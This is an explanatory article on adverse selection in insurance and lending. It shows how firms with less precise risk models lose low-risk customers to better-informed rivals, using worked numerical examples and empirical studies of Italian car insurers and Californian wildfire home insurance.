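# Adverse selection as the mechanism forcing lenders and insurers to adopt better predictive models

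## How risk is priced, and how a rival's knowledge becomes a firm's problem

Adverse selection is the tendency of a firm to attract customers who cost it more than its price allowed for, because someone else knows more about those customers than the firm does. Economists first studied the problem in markets such as insurance and lending, where a firm learns what a customer costs only after the sale. A car insurer sets the premium before it knows who will crash, and a bank sets the interest rate before it knows who will repay, so both must base their prices on forecasts. In the textbook account, the customer has the better forecast. A competing insurer or bank with a better predictive model can also have it, which gives the firm with the worse forecast a commercial reason to improve. Whether that reason is strong enough to force firms to adopt models, and whether adopting a model means taking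 people out of the decision, are separate questions with separate evidence.

### Expected loss and the prices built on it

A customer's expected loss is what that customer will cost the insurer or lender on average. In insurance, Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance*, write it as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. A driver with a 5% chance of causing a €6,000 claim this year has an expected loss of €300, although the actual bill will be either nothing or €6,000. For loans, the international bank capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) use the probability of default, the share of the money the lender loses in a default, and the amount outstanding at the time. If a borrower with a 4% chance of default takes a one-year loan of €10,000, and the lender would recover 40% of the principal, a default would lose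 the lender €6,000. The expected loss is 4% of that, or €240. A BIS note on the rules explains that banks cannot know what they will lose in a particular year, but they can forecast the average, and they treat it as a cost of doing business that they cover partly through the price of the loan.

The break-even price is the one at which the firm neither gains nor loses on average. If the insurer spends €80 a year on administering the policy, its break-even premium for the driver is €380. If the lender pays 3% for its own funds, it must get back €10,300 per loan on average. Recoveries after default supply €160 of that (4% of €4,000), so repayments must supply the other €10,140. Only 96 borrowers in 100 repay, so each of them must pay about €10,560, which is an interest rate of about 5.6%.

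Firms can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them by sorting people into risk classes, which are groups with similar expected losses that can be identified by traits such as age or payment history. Suppose half the insurer's drivers have a 3% chance of the €6,000 claim and half have a 7% chance. With coarse pricing, which sets one price for a broad group of unlike risks, everybody pays €380. With fine pricing, which sets separate prices for narrower groups, the safer half pays €260 and the other half €500. Similarly, if half the borrowers have a 2% chance of default and half have a 6% chance, the single loan rate of 5.6% splits into about 4.3% and 7.0%. People in the same class rarely all carry the same risk. Dionne and Rothschild (2012), in *Risk Classification and Health Insurance*, call classification perfect only when they do, and give the gene for Huntington's disease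 as a case that comes close. Classification by the breast cancer genes is further from perfect because some women without them still face a high risk.

A firm can charge a thousand different premiums and still get most of them wrong, because prices are only as accurate as the risk estimates behind them. Its ability to compete depends on signal precision, meaning how closely its estimate of a customer's risk tracks the true risk.

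Insurers check their prices afterwards with the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. At a premium of €400 and average claims of €300, the ratio is 75%. If the drivers who actually sign up cost €360 on average, it rises to 90%, and after the €80 of administration the insurer loses €40 a policy. Lenders more often watch the loss rate, which is losses as a share of the money lent and comes to 2.4% for the €10,000 loan. Adverse selection is only one of several possible causes of a bad ratio. For American personal car insurance, the loss ratio fell from 77.1% in the first half of 2023 to 61.2% in the first half of 2025, according to *US Personal Auto Insurance Segment Sustains Underwriting Turnaround Into 2025* (2025), a report by the insurance rating firm AM Best. Premium increases contributed heavily to that improvement. Insurers taking good drivers from one another cannot cause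 a change of that size across a whole industry, because those drivers all stay in the industry total.

### Underwriters and scoring models

An underwriter is the employee who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), before automation analysts judged each application from their own experience, sometimes with the help of house rules, and two analysts could weigh the same fact differently. A credit-scoring model uses records of past borrowers to estimate which recorded traits were associated with default, then turns a new applicant's traits into one number that ranks the applicant against others. Some lenders decide by the score alone, while others have a person review the model's recommendation and change it if necessary before the decision takes effect. A decision that departs from the recommendation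 is called an override.

The two methods use different kinds of information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, distinguish hard information, which is nearly always numerical and means the same to whoever receives it, from soft information, which loses part of its meaning away from the person and setting that produced it. A record of bills paid on time is hard information, while a loan officer's impression, after years of dealings, that a borrower is honest is soft. The officer could rate honesty from one to five and file the rating, but a colleague in another city would not know what this officer means by a three. Liberti and Petersen treat the distinction as a continuum, and people have long converted soft information into harder forms. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies gathered facts and gossip from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to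 two ratings, one for a trader's wealth and one for general credit. These ratings left out most of what the informants knew, but they let a merchant sell on credit to a stranger hundreds of miles away.

A person's assessment of risk is not necessarily coarse. A clerk who reads premiums off a table with two age bands makes coarse distinctions, but so does a formula with three inputs. A loan officer who knows that one of two restaurants with identical accounts has just lost its chef can draw a finer distinction than any score computed from the accounts. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, by Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, cites substantial earlier research in which soft information helped loan officers screen borrowers. The Federal Reserve also recorded the view that a person can take account of an applicant's explanation for a missed payment, or spot an error in the file. However,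 Staten (2008) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that scoring had allowed lenders to sort borrowers better by their likelihood of default. There was little public evidence comparing the two methods at the time. The Federal Reserve noted that most of the data belonged to private firms and often came from evaluations done many years earlier.

Adverse selection hurts firms that judge risk less accurately than their rivals, so relying on human judgment is a disadvantage only where it is less accurate. Algorithms also differ in accuracy. *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared the premiums of Italian car insurers with the claims their customers later made and found large differences in precision between the companies' rating algorithms.

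### When the customer knows more

The founding paper on adverse selection, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), describes a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to change hands, but at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and three quarters of p to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 found it so hard to get health insurance: as the premium rises, the people still willing to pay it are increasingly those who are sure they will need treatment. In a 1956 survey he cites, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital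 insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, added competition between insurers. In their model, customers know their own chance of an accident but insurers do not. If everyone buys the same policy at the average price, a newcomer can offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. Careful drivers prefer the new policy and accident-prone drivers prefer the fuller cover, so the newcomer attracts the careful ones without having to identify them. The original insurer is left with customers who cost more than they pay, so the shared policy cannot last. The only arrangement that might last is one in which high risks buy full cover at a high price and low risks buy only partial cover.

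In lending, the interest rate affects who applies. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) considers safe borrowers who will pay up to a certain rate and risky ones who will pay more. If a bank that cannot tell them apart raises its rate just above the safe group's limit, it loses all its safe applicants and its average return drops. High rates can also push the remaining borrowers toward riskier projects. The bank may therefore do better to keep its rate down and turn away some applicants who look identical to the ones it accepts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof, Stiglitz and Michael Spence shared that year, wrote that borrowers with weak prospects may crowd out everyone else.

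### When the rival knows more

In all three models the firms are equally ignorant, so none is at a disadvantage. That changes when one firm forecasts better than its competitors. Akerlof came close to this idea when he wrote that insurers "do their own 'adverse selection'". Through group health policies, they selected people healthy enough to hold a job and left the rest to look elsewhere. But as Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi (2025) point out in *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss*, theorists continued in most cases to assume that the policyholder had the informational advantage. In their own model the customer has no private knowledge, and two insurers hold different, imperfect estimates of the customer's risk, as they might if they used different algorithms or data.

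For the 2016 Super Bowl, the American lender SoFi prepared an advertisement that labelled passers-by "great" or "not great" and ended with "Find out if you're great at SoFi.com. You're probably not." It cut the last three words before the broadcast. In *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets*, a Bank of England working paper, Siciliani and Eccles (2024) interpreted the line as a lender's boast that it knows borrowers better than competing lenders do, and better than the borrowers know themselves. In their model, safe borrowers always repay, risky borrowers never do, and no borrower knows which type they are. A lender that pays c to raise each euro and lends to a pool in which a share μ will repay must ask for c/μ back per euro lent to break even.

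That formula shows how a lender can lose money when a rival gets better at predicting who will repay. Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow €1,000, 900 of them are safe and will repay, the other 100 will repay nothing, and funds cost 3%. A lender that cannot tell them apart breaks even at an interest rate of 14.4% (1.03/0.9 = 1.144). Now a competitor acquires a screening model that correctly classifies 90% of safe and risky borrowers alike. The model passes 810 safe borrowers and 10 risky ones, a group on which the competitor breaks even at about 4.3%. It can offer them 10%, earn a good margin and take them all. The first lender still advertises 14.4%, which was the right price for the whole population, but only the 180 people the model rejected are left to accept it, and half of them will never repay. Lending to them costs €185,400 including interest on the funds, and the lender gets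 back €103,000. It loses €82,400 even though its own forecast is no worse than before and no borrower has hidden anything.

This is adverse selection between firms. Economists call it cream skimming in insurance, when a better-informed company uses lower prices to attract low-risk customers whom its competitor overcharges. In lending, they call it the winner's curse, because a borrower is likely to be riskier if better-informed lenders have already declined. Cosconati and colleagues found that Italian insurers with less precise ratings tended to attract more high-risk drivers.

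What a firm can do about its losses depends on whether its customers or a competitor hold the better information. If customers know their own risk, an insurer can offer a menu of policies and let people sort themselves, as Rothschild and Stiglitz described. A menu reveals nothing about customers who have no private knowledge of their risk. If a competitor predicts that risk better, the firm has to match the competitor's forecast or find some other way to cope with a worse one. The competitor's advantage doesn't have to rest on secret data. In Dionne and Rothschild's example, if health insurers ignore age, any one of them can profit by offering a cheaper policy to the young. Every insurer can see a customer's age, so the advantage comes from using it. Access to the same data may not close such a gap, because, as Cosconati and colleagues stress, firms also differ in their ability to analyse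 what they have.

But better knowledge does not always lead to finer prices. In some equilibria of the model by Abrardi and colleagues, both insurers make the same offer whatever their risk estimates, and both earn a profit. If one undercuts the other, a customer may take the low price as a sign that she is a better risk than she had thought, and so value insurance less. This result assumes that customers infer their own risk from the prices they are offered, which is a lot to expect of someone renewing a car policy. Still, it shows that an insurer that learns more about its customers must also decide whether to price differently.

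### Lower cost and faster answers

Firms also automate because a model is cheaper and faster than an underwriter. The Federal Reserve listed speed, low expense and consistency as the advantages that advocates claimed for credit scoring, and greater accuracy as a further, potential advantage. Staten's testimony likewise listed faster and far cheaper decisions alongside better sorting. People confuse speed, lower cost and accuracy because the same software usually provides all three, but they affect a firm in different ways.

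Adverse selection always works by worsening a firm's mix of customers, whereas high processing costs and slow decisions can hurt a firm without changing the mix. If a manual decision costs €50 more than an automated one, a firm that keeps its underwriters is €50 worse off on every application, good risk or bad. It can recover the money if its customers will pay a little more for personal attention. A firm that answers slowly loses applicants to faster rivals. In the simplest case it loses safe and risky ones alike, so it shrinks without its average customer getting worse, though delay will also spoil the mix if the safest applicants have the most offers. When a firm raises its prices to cover losses from adverse selection, it may drive away more of the good risks it still has, so a price rise that would cover high processing costs can make adverse selection worse.

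A model exactly as accurate as the underwriter it replaces would save time and money without giving competitors a selection advantage to exploit. A slower, more expensive method that forecasts better, whether it relies on people, software or both, would give a firm an advantage in selecting risks but take more time and money to run. Among Italian car insurers, Cosconati and colleagues found that the companies with less accurate rating algorithms tended to have more efficient cost structures, which gave them an advantage to set against the worse risks they attracted.

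## How a finer-pricing insurer leaves its rivals with worse risks

An insurer can start skimming cream when it discovers a trait that divides one of its risk classes into groups with different expected losses. Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook *Ratemaking* gives the example of motorcycle insurance, where premiums originally ignored the rider's age. The first companies to recognise that age predicted risk charged young riders more and, to keep total revenue unchanged, charged everyone else less. They took a large share of the profitable adult riders from their competitors, and the young riders they kept now paid enough to be profitable too.

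The new trait may come from material that insurers already have. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes an insurer that uses an image model to find deteriorated roofs among houses with the same premium. The model is already trained on other pictures, so an insurer doesn't have to develop its own. A company with that information can charge the owners of sound roofs less and win them from its rivals. A household with a bad roof may have to pay more even though the roof is no worse than the year before.

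### Two insurers and a thousand drivers

Suppose insurers A and B each cover 500 drivers, of whom 250 are low-risk, with an expected loss of €400 a year each, and 250 are high-risk, with an expected loss of €800. Neither company can tell them apart, so both charge everyone €600 and, ignoring administration costs, break even. Each low-risk driver pays €200 too much, which offsets the €200 that a high-risk driver underpays.

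B now finds a predictor that separates the two groups perfectly. B charges low-risk drivers €440 and high-risk drivers €840, which is €40 more than the average cost per driver in each group. Every year, 30% of the drivers in each group compare prices and take the cheaper offer, while the rest renew without comparing. A has no such predictor, and each year it resets its single price to its average cost per driver from the previous year.

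In the first year, 75 of A's low-risk drivers move to B to save €160, and 75 of B's high-risk drivers move to A, which charges €600 instead of B's €840. A still has 500 customers and the same premium income, so it sees no problem until the claims arrive. But 325 of its customers are now high-risk, its average cost is €660, and it loses €30,000. A raises its price to €660, which would have covered last year's claims, but by then another 30% of its remaining low-risk drivers have left.

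| Year | A's price | Low-risk share of A's drivers | A's average cost | A's loss for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €600 | 35% | €660 | €30,000 |
| 2 | €660 | 25% | €702 | €21,000 |
| 3 | €702 | 17% | €731 | €14,700 |
| 4 | €731 | 12% | €752 | €10,300 |
| 10 | €792 | 1% | €794 | €1,200 |

A's average cost in year *t* is 800 − 200 × 0.7^*t*, which approaches €800. A loses money every year because its price is always a year out of date. The losses shrink as it has fewer low-risk drivers left to lose, and they eventually total €100,000. B used to break even and now earns €40 on each of its 500 customers, or €20,000 a year, including on the high-risk drivers who haven't left yet.

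B has to raise the price for high-risk drivers as well as cut it for low-risk ones. If it charged low-risk drivers €440 but left everyone else at €600, it would earn €13,000 in the first year from its 325 low-risk drivers and lose €50,000 on its 250 high-risk ones. Even so, insurers are sometimes reluctant to raise prices for riskier drivers. In telematics programmes, insurers set premiums using data on how people drive, often from a device in the car. According to the research firm Celent's *The other auto insurance telematics shoe drops* (2015), American insurers had until then deliberately limited the impact of these programmes on riskier drivers.

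If every driver shops in the first year, all 500 low-risk drivers go to B and all 500 high-risk drivers go to A, which collects €600 each from people who cost €800 each and loses the full €100,000 in one year. In the second year, A charges €800 and breaks even. Its customers stay because B would charge them €840. A now insures only high-risk drivers, without having chosen to. Werner and Modlin list this as one of three possible outcomes, although in their version the company chooses to specialise. The other two are that the company improves its own risk classes or becomes insolvent. An insurer with less than €100,000 of capital would not survive long enough to specialise.

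An insurer can also select better risks while still charging everyone the average price. Where the law allows, it can use the new trait to decide whom to advertise to and whom to accept. Werner and Modlin note that such a company eventually insures good enough risks to lower its average price as well.

### What sets the speed

According to Blier-Wong, the consequences of a finer distinction depend on whether insurers may use the information, what contracts competitors offer, and whether policyholders are willing to switch. If B is allowed to use its predictor, the pace depends on the numbers in the example. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

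| Case | A's average cost, year 1 | Year 3 | Eventually | A's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | €660 | €731 | €800 | €100,000 |
| 10% of drivers shop each year | €620 | €654 | €800 | €100,000 |
| Everyone shops at once | €800 | €800 | €800 | €100,000 |
| The two groups cost €500 and €700 | €630 | €666 | €700 | €50,000 |
| B's predictor is right 80% of the time | €636 | €679 | €720 | €60,000 |
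| A's new prices take effect a year later | €660 | €731 | €800 | €200,000 |

The share of drivers who shop changes how quickly A loses money, but not the total. A's price starts at €600 and eventually has to reach €800, and its yearly losses per customer always add up to that €200 difference. It still helps A a lot when fewer drivers shop, because A has more time to copy B. If A gets an equally good predictor after three years, it will have lost €65,700 when 30% of drivers shop and €27,100 when 10% do.

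Werner and Modlin give an example in which adverse selection works slowly. Two companies have 50,000 customers each. Half of each company's customers cost $130 and half cost $230, and one in ten shops around at renewal. The company that charges everyone the same premium loses $250,000 in the first year and raises its premium from $180 to $185. By the fifth year it charges $197.20 and still has 14,762 of its original 25,000 low-risk customers. Its managers could easily mistake ordinary claims inflation for the cause of the first few increases.

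A's potential loss depends on how much risk varies within the class. If the two groups cost €500 and €700, the total loss halves. A low-risk driver would also save only €60 by switching to B, instead of €160, so fewer people would bother to move and the process would be slower than the table suggests.

An imperfect predictor has much the same effect as a narrower spread. If B puts 80% of each group in the right class, the drivers it labels low-risk cost €480 on average and those it labels high-risk cost €720. With its €40 margin, B charges €520 and €760. At 60% accuracy, which is still better than guesswork, B would have to charge €600 for a driver it labels low-risk. That is A's price, so no driver would gain by switching to B.

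Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of a predictor, because an insurer wins the customers for whom its price is lower than its rivals', including people whose risk it has underestimated. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared XGBoost, a machine-learning method, with versions of the regression models that insurers have long used. XGBoost predicted more accurately, but on both of the study's datasets it tended to attract higher-risk customers, while the regression models tended to attract lower-risk ones. The study inferred this from a chart comparing the models, not from observing real customers switch insurers, and the models differed in how they tried to make prices fair. Still, the result suggests that the model with the smallest average error may not attract the best customers.

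Actuaries have a more direct test of whether a competitor could use a new model to take profitable customers. Meyers, Frees and Cummings (2015), in *Evaluating Predictive Models with the Gini Index*, rank customers by the ratio of the new model's premium to the existing one, with those due the largest discounts first. They compare each group's share of the premiums with its share of the losses. In their illustration, the first customers in the ranking pay 50% of the premiums and cause 41.6% of the losses, so a competitor with the new model could profitably take them. If the new model added nothing, the two shares would be equal throughout the ranking.

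A's losses also depend on how fast it can reprice. An annual cycle is realistic for car insurance, since policies in the Dutch portfolio analysed in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) generally last one year. That study also cites simulations in which insurers adjust their premiums to competitors' offers from the year before. But in many places insurers need a regulator's approval to change their rates, and Werner and Modlin warn that any delay makes the losses worse. In the worked example, one extra year of delay doubles the total loss to €200,000. If A could predict this year's mix of drivers, it could charge €660 straight away and lose no money. Its low-risk drivers would still leave, because B offers them €440 whether A charges €600 or €660.

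### When a price rise drives out the next group

In the example so far, the same 30% of drivers shop whatever A charges. In a real market, a large renewal bill gives drivers a reason to shop around. Suppose A's increases lead 40% of its low-risk drivers to shop in the second year and 50% in the third, while everyone else shops at the old rate. A's average cost in the third year is then €755 instead of €731. A higher price worsens A's mix of drivers, which raises the price again. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, calls this feedback the adverse selection spiral or death spiral.

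The feedback is easier to see with more than two levels of risk. In a presentation to actuaries, Cummings imagined two companies, Laggard Insurance and Luminary Mutual. Each has three customers, who cost $600, $800 and $1,000 to insure, and adds 10% for profit. Laggard charges everyone $880, while Luminary charges $660, $880 and $1,100. In the first year Laggard loses its $600 customer and gains Luminary's $1,000 one. Its $800 customer stays because both companies charge $880. But Laggard has lost $160, so it raises its price to $1,027, and the $800 customer leaves too. After one more increase, to $1,100, Laggard has a single customer.

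Laggard might try to stop this by accepting a smaller profit. If it added 5% instead of 10%, it would charge $840 and win both of the $800 customers. It would also have both of the $1,000 customers, so it would collect $3,360 and pay out $3,600. It would lose $240, compared with $160 at the higher price.

Cummings used the example to argue that insurers undervalue better risk classification when they compare it with their current profits. Laggard expected a profit of $240 and got a loss of $160, so it could have spent $400 on finer pricing that year and been no worse off. Actuaries called this figure the value of lift. Meyers and colleagues later pointed out that it relied on strong assumptions, including that customers respond perfectly to price, and left out the cost of building and maintaining the better model. If half of Laggard's customers never compared prices, finer pricing would be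 worth much less to it.

Customers' reluctance to switch can even stop a spiral from starting. Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn (2019), in a preliminary draft of *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance*, studied MetroMile, an American start-up that charged drivers by the mile. People who drive little tend to have fewer accidents and stand to save the most. But very few drivers had chosen its policy, even though many would have saved money, and per-mile insurance would have remained a niche product if reluctance had stayed that strong. The economists simulated a market in which the reluctance faded steadily to nothing over ten years. People switched slowly at first and then much faster, as conventional policies lost low-mileage drivers and became more expensive. By the last year, nearly 80% of the market had switched to per-mile insurance, and the economists thought many conventional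 insurers would probably be selling it too. That outcome depends mainly on the assumption that reluctance would disappear, which the economists chose for illustration.

### Credit scores and driving data

Cather's *Cream Skimming* (2018) gives the fullest treatment of what happens to insurers that are slow to adopt a pricing innovation. His model follows the same steps as the example of A and B, and its policyholders are risk-averse, meaning they will pay somewhat more than their expected loss to avoid the chance of a large bill. This helps explain why a single average price can last for years. A low-risk driver may dislike paying €600 for cover that costs the insurer €400, but she may prefer it to having no insurance, so she leaves only when another insurer offers a better price.

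Cather illustrates the model with two cases from American car insurance. In the 1990s, insurers began to use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from parts of a person's credit history. They added the scores to their existing pricing systems and used them to find low-risk customers who were paying too much elsewhere. Cather documents how quickly rivals adopted the scores to reduce their own exposure to adverse selection. According to a trade article, PropertyCasualty360's *5 reasons to embrace telematics for the connected car* (2016), companies that did not adopt credit scoring suffered adverse selection and either went through consolidation or went out of business. It also reported that 95% of car insurers used the scores in states that allow them. The article gives no figures for the failures, and it was urging insurers to adopt telematics.

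That innovation, telematics, is Cather's second case. A credit score is an indirect sign of how someone drives, whereas a telematics device can record speeding and mileage. Fujii and Nishizawa (2025) note in *Cream Skimming and Technological Innovations in Automobile Insurance Market* that an insurer that collects such records may be able to sign up only people with low accident rates. The insurer must first persuade drivers to take part, and Blier-Wong cites later work by Cather on a setting where lower-risk policyholders are more likely to do so. A model built from their records may therefore be less accurate for customers who don't take part.

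Insurers and some of their critics disagree about whether this competition does any good. Cather regards adverse selection as a harmful by-product of healthy competition to give low-risk customers a price closer to what they cost. Wykle (2023), in *Risk Classification*, a working paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, argues that credit-based pricing adds expense without making the market more efficient. Few people would claim that it makes anyone drive more carefully or changes who buys insurance, so in his view only the companies that sell the credit data benefit. The worked example fits his argument in one respect, since the thousand drivers cause €600,000 of expected losses a year both before and after B's discovery. But once B has the predictor, A has a reason to pay for one to avoid its own losses, even if both companies would have been better off had nobody invented it.

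Cather demonstrates and illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it across a market. Credit scores could have spread rapidly because insurers feared being left with the bad risks, or simply because the scores were a cheap way to predict claims. The reported failures don't settle the matter either, since a badly run insurer might adopt credit scores late and lose money for unrelated reasons. Public evidence is scarce partly because, as Cather notes, insurers treat the important decisions about such innovations as trade secrets. To measure the effect, researchers need data on what competing companies charge and what their customers later cost them. They have since obtained such data in Italy and California.

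## How large the effect is in car and home insurance

Economists have used insurance records from Italy and California to measure how much a rival's better risk information worsens an insurer's mix of customers. Italy's insurance supervisor, IVASS, keeps a sample of car insurance contracts that tracks drivers' prices, insurers and claims, even when they change company. In Rome, companies with less precise risk estimates tended to have riskier customers. In California, home insurers must publicly file their pricing formulas with the state. If owners always took the cheaper offer, the houses that five insurers would win from State Farm, their better-informed rival, would have expected wildfire losses about 40% to 75% higher than those of similarly rated houses that State Farm would win. That estimate falls sharply if switching is costly.

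### Car insurance in Rome

Cosconati and colleagues studied 124,428 liability contracts that drivers in the province of Rome took out with a new insurer between 2013 and 2021. The law requires every driver to have this cover and forbids insurers to turn anyone away, so if a company ends up with risky drivers, the reason can't be that safe drivers have given up insurance or that other companies have refused the risky ones. Drivers also can't sort themselves by buying more or less cover, as they do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, because very few contracts have a deductible and claims almost never exceed the legal minimum cover. Prices and drivers' preferences for particular companies are therefore the main remaining reasons why good and bad risks end up with different insurers.

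Italy's national system puts drivers into 18 classes according to their accident record, but about 80% of them are in the best class, so insurers have good reason to look for information of their own. In a survey of five large insurers, some used a driver's occupation, marital status or annual mileage to set prices and others did not. An accident in the previous five years added €74 to the premium at one insurer and €181 at another.

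The researchers could not see any insurer's risk estimates, so they inferred how precise those estimates were from prices and later claims. The average driver in the sample makes about one claim in twelve years, so a single year without a claim reveals little about a driver's risk. They followed drivers for several years and across companies to estimate how expected loss varied among people who paid the same insurer the same price.

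The contracts show only the prices that drivers accepted, and drivers are more likely to accept low ones. Suppose an insurer quotes €400 to 100 drivers and €600 to another 100, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second accept. Dividing the number of contracts at each price by the acceptance rate, 40% or 10%, recovers the 100 quotes made at that price. The real acceptance rates are unknown and depend on what other insurers quoted. The researchers therefore started with a guess and repeated the calculation for all the companies until the quotes and acceptance rates were consistent with each other.

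The quotes let them separate an insurer's pricing policy from its errors. In their model, an insurer's signal about a driver is the driver's true expected loss plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The insurer uses the signal to estimate the expected loss, allowing for the possibility that it has underestimated the losses of drivers who accept its quotes. It then charges α + β × the estimate, choosing α and β to maximise its profit.

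Suppose two insurers quote an average of €350 to drivers who cost €200, and €550 to drivers who cost €500. If one quotes nearly all the €200 drivers between €330 and €370, and the other quotes them anything from €200 to €500, the second has the larger σ. The researchers could not rely only on how steeply each company's average price rises with risk, because a company that handles claims at low cost might raise its prices less steeply to attract risky drivers.

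The most precise company had a σ of €1,053. The two least precise had σs of €1,580 and €1,638, 50% and 56% larger. Even the smallest σ is more than twice the average premium of €478, so an insurer that based its prices on its signals alone would quote absurd prices. In the model, insurers combine each signal with what they know about drivers in general, and a company with a less precise signal keeps its estimates closer to the average.

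The researchers found a correlation of 0.78 between σ and customers' average expected loss across the ten largest companies and a group of all the others. Firm 8, one of the two least precise companies, paid out more than double the market average in claims per customer. With only eleven data points, the two least precise companies, which lie well away from the rest, could account for much of the correlation. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared the companies' rankings, which limits the influence of extreme values.

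Part of the pattern may come from drivers' preferences. Apart from price, high-risk drivers liked Firm 8 more than low-risk drivers did, while low-risk drivers more strongly favored the two most precise companies. Among non-elderly drivers, the estimates imply that the difference in liking for Firm 8 was worth about the same as a price cut of €190 to €350, depending on the place and period. However, when the researchers simulated a privacy rule that made every insurer equally imprecise but left drivers' preferences and the companies' costs unchanged, the differences in average risk nearly disappeared. Within the model, then, differences in precision cause most of the sorting.

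The less precise insurers also spent less on serving each customer, with a correlation of −0.72 between σ and that cost. But the two least precise companies had the highest estimated cost per euro of claims. These cost figures are less secure than the evidence on risk because they are inferred from prices, on the assumption that each company set its prices to maximise its profit. That assumption implies that renewals and sales of other policies make a new customer worth between €858 and €2,132 to the insurer, before claims and on top of the premium, which is a lot for someone who pays €478 a year. If a company charged low prices for some other reason, such as to gain market share, this method could underestimate its costs.

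A company's costs may also have influenced how precisely it chose to estimate risk. An insurer that can serve risky drivers cheaply has less reason to pay for a better algorithm, and the model does not account for that choice.

A company in this study could score well on precision because of its software or its staff, so the score does not measure automation. Large Italian insurers sell mainly through agents, who can offer discounts and may know how a customer drives. If an agent gives a discount to a driver she knows to be careful, the company's prices follow risk more closely and it appears more precise, whereas a discount for a friend makes it appear less precise. The researchers treated agents' knowledge, pricing algorithms and information from a customer's other policies as a single "black box" because they did not have the data to separate them.

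The sample contains only new customers, the people insurers know least about. Differences between companies are probably smaller for drivers who have stayed for years, since even an insurer with a poor algorithm can learn from their claims.

### Wildfire insurance in California

The Rome data show which company insured each driver and what the driver cost, but researchers had to infer how much the company knew. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how each insurer classified the wildfire risk of Californian houses and what it would charge, but not which houses it insured. Neither study follows a company before and after it improved its model, so both compare companies that may differ in other ways.

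The Californian sample has about 95,000 houses in 400 zip codes with meaningful wildfire risk. The researchers took each house's expected yearly loss from a catastrophe model by the data company CoreLogic. The model simulates thousands of possible years of fires. The average expected loss was $303, but almost 5% of the houses had an expected loss above $1,300. Differences between zip codes accounted for only 46% of the variation, so houses in the same zip code could face very different risks.

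The researchers then used the filings, some more than 10,000 pages long, to work out what six large insurers would charge for each house. They assumed every owner was a married 45-year-old with no recent claims. The five companies that operated across the state had similar average prices, between about $2,300 and $2,500 a year, but the highest and lowest offers for the same house differed by almost $1,500 on average.

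State Farm, California's largest home insurer, divided the state into squares one kilometre wide. Its roughly 12,000 wildfire classes accounted for 82% of the variation in expected loss. Allstate's classes accounted for 18%, and were based on a CoreLogic score from 5 to 100 that reflects features such as slope and vegetation. All six companies priced wildfire risk with a formula, so the study compares finer formulas with coarser ones and provides no evidence about human underwriters.

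Insurers keep their customer lists confidential, so the researchers simulated competition between State Farm and one rival at a time, assigning each house to the company with the lower filed price. If two houses have the same CoreLogic score, State Farm can undercut Allstate on the one in the safer square.

Boomhower and colleagues report that among houses Allstate's system rated the same, those Allstate won had expected wildfire losses about 50% higher than those State Farm won. Their estimate is a difference of 0.52 in logarithms, which is actually 68%. The gap was $116 a year, or 38% of the average expected loss. The dollar figure gives more weight to the few houses with very high risk and is closer to what an insurer would notice in its claims.

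The next table converts the logarithmic estimates exactly. The last three columns show how much higher the expected wildfire loss was for houses each company won than for similarly rated houses State Farm won, depending on what it cost an owner to switch.

| State Farm's rival | Variation in wildfire risk captured by its classes | No switching cost | $100 switching cost | $500 switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
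| Allstate | 18% | 68% | 60% | 23% |
| Nationwide | 16% | 39% | 42% | 25% |
| USAA | 43% | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Liberty Mutual | 47% | 48% | 43% | 13% |
| AAA Southern California | 13% | 75% | 73% | 31% |

Coarser classes do not always lead to worse selection. Nationwide's classes captured much less of the variation than USAA's, but with no switching cost its gap was smaller. One likely reason is that Nationwide charged so much in the riskiest classes that it won few houses there. When the researchers let all six companies compete at once, Nationwide won 25% of the houses overall but only 3% of those with high wildfire scores. The houses that Nationwide and State Farm won were not clearly riskier than others in the same class. The other four companies won houses with expected losses 49% to 94% higher than others in the same class.

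A $500 switching cost reduces Allstate's gap from 68% to 23%, and the gap disappears if nobody ever moves. The researchers modeled this by assigning each house at random to one of the two companies, then letting the owner move only if the saving exceeded the switching cost. In the earlier example of insurers A and B, having fewer drivers shop around only delayed A's losses. A switching cost can prevent some losses entirely, because an owner who would save $300 a year by moving, but sees the move as costing $500, stays for as long as prices remain the same.

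Boomhower and colleagues cite estimates that switching car insurer in the United States costs about $40, plus $35 to $170 for the search, and that switching health insurance costs $300 to $600. Californians cancelled only about 8% of home policies a year despite large differences in price, so the $500 column may be closer to the truth than the first column. But some owners may compare insurers only when they buy a house, and the typical owner stays for 11 to 13 years. Selection could therefore be slow but not weak, because new buyers have no old insurer to leave.

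The filed prices suggest that the less-informed companies were protecting themselves. For every extra dollar of expected wildfire loss, an insurer needs an extra dollar of premium to cover claims and, by the researchers' calculation, up to 18 cents more for the capital it must hold against a disastrous year. For each extra dollar of expected loss, State Farm's premiums rose by $1.10, USAA's by $2.17, Liberty Mutual's by $2.46, Allstate's by $2.87 and Nationwide's by $3.42.

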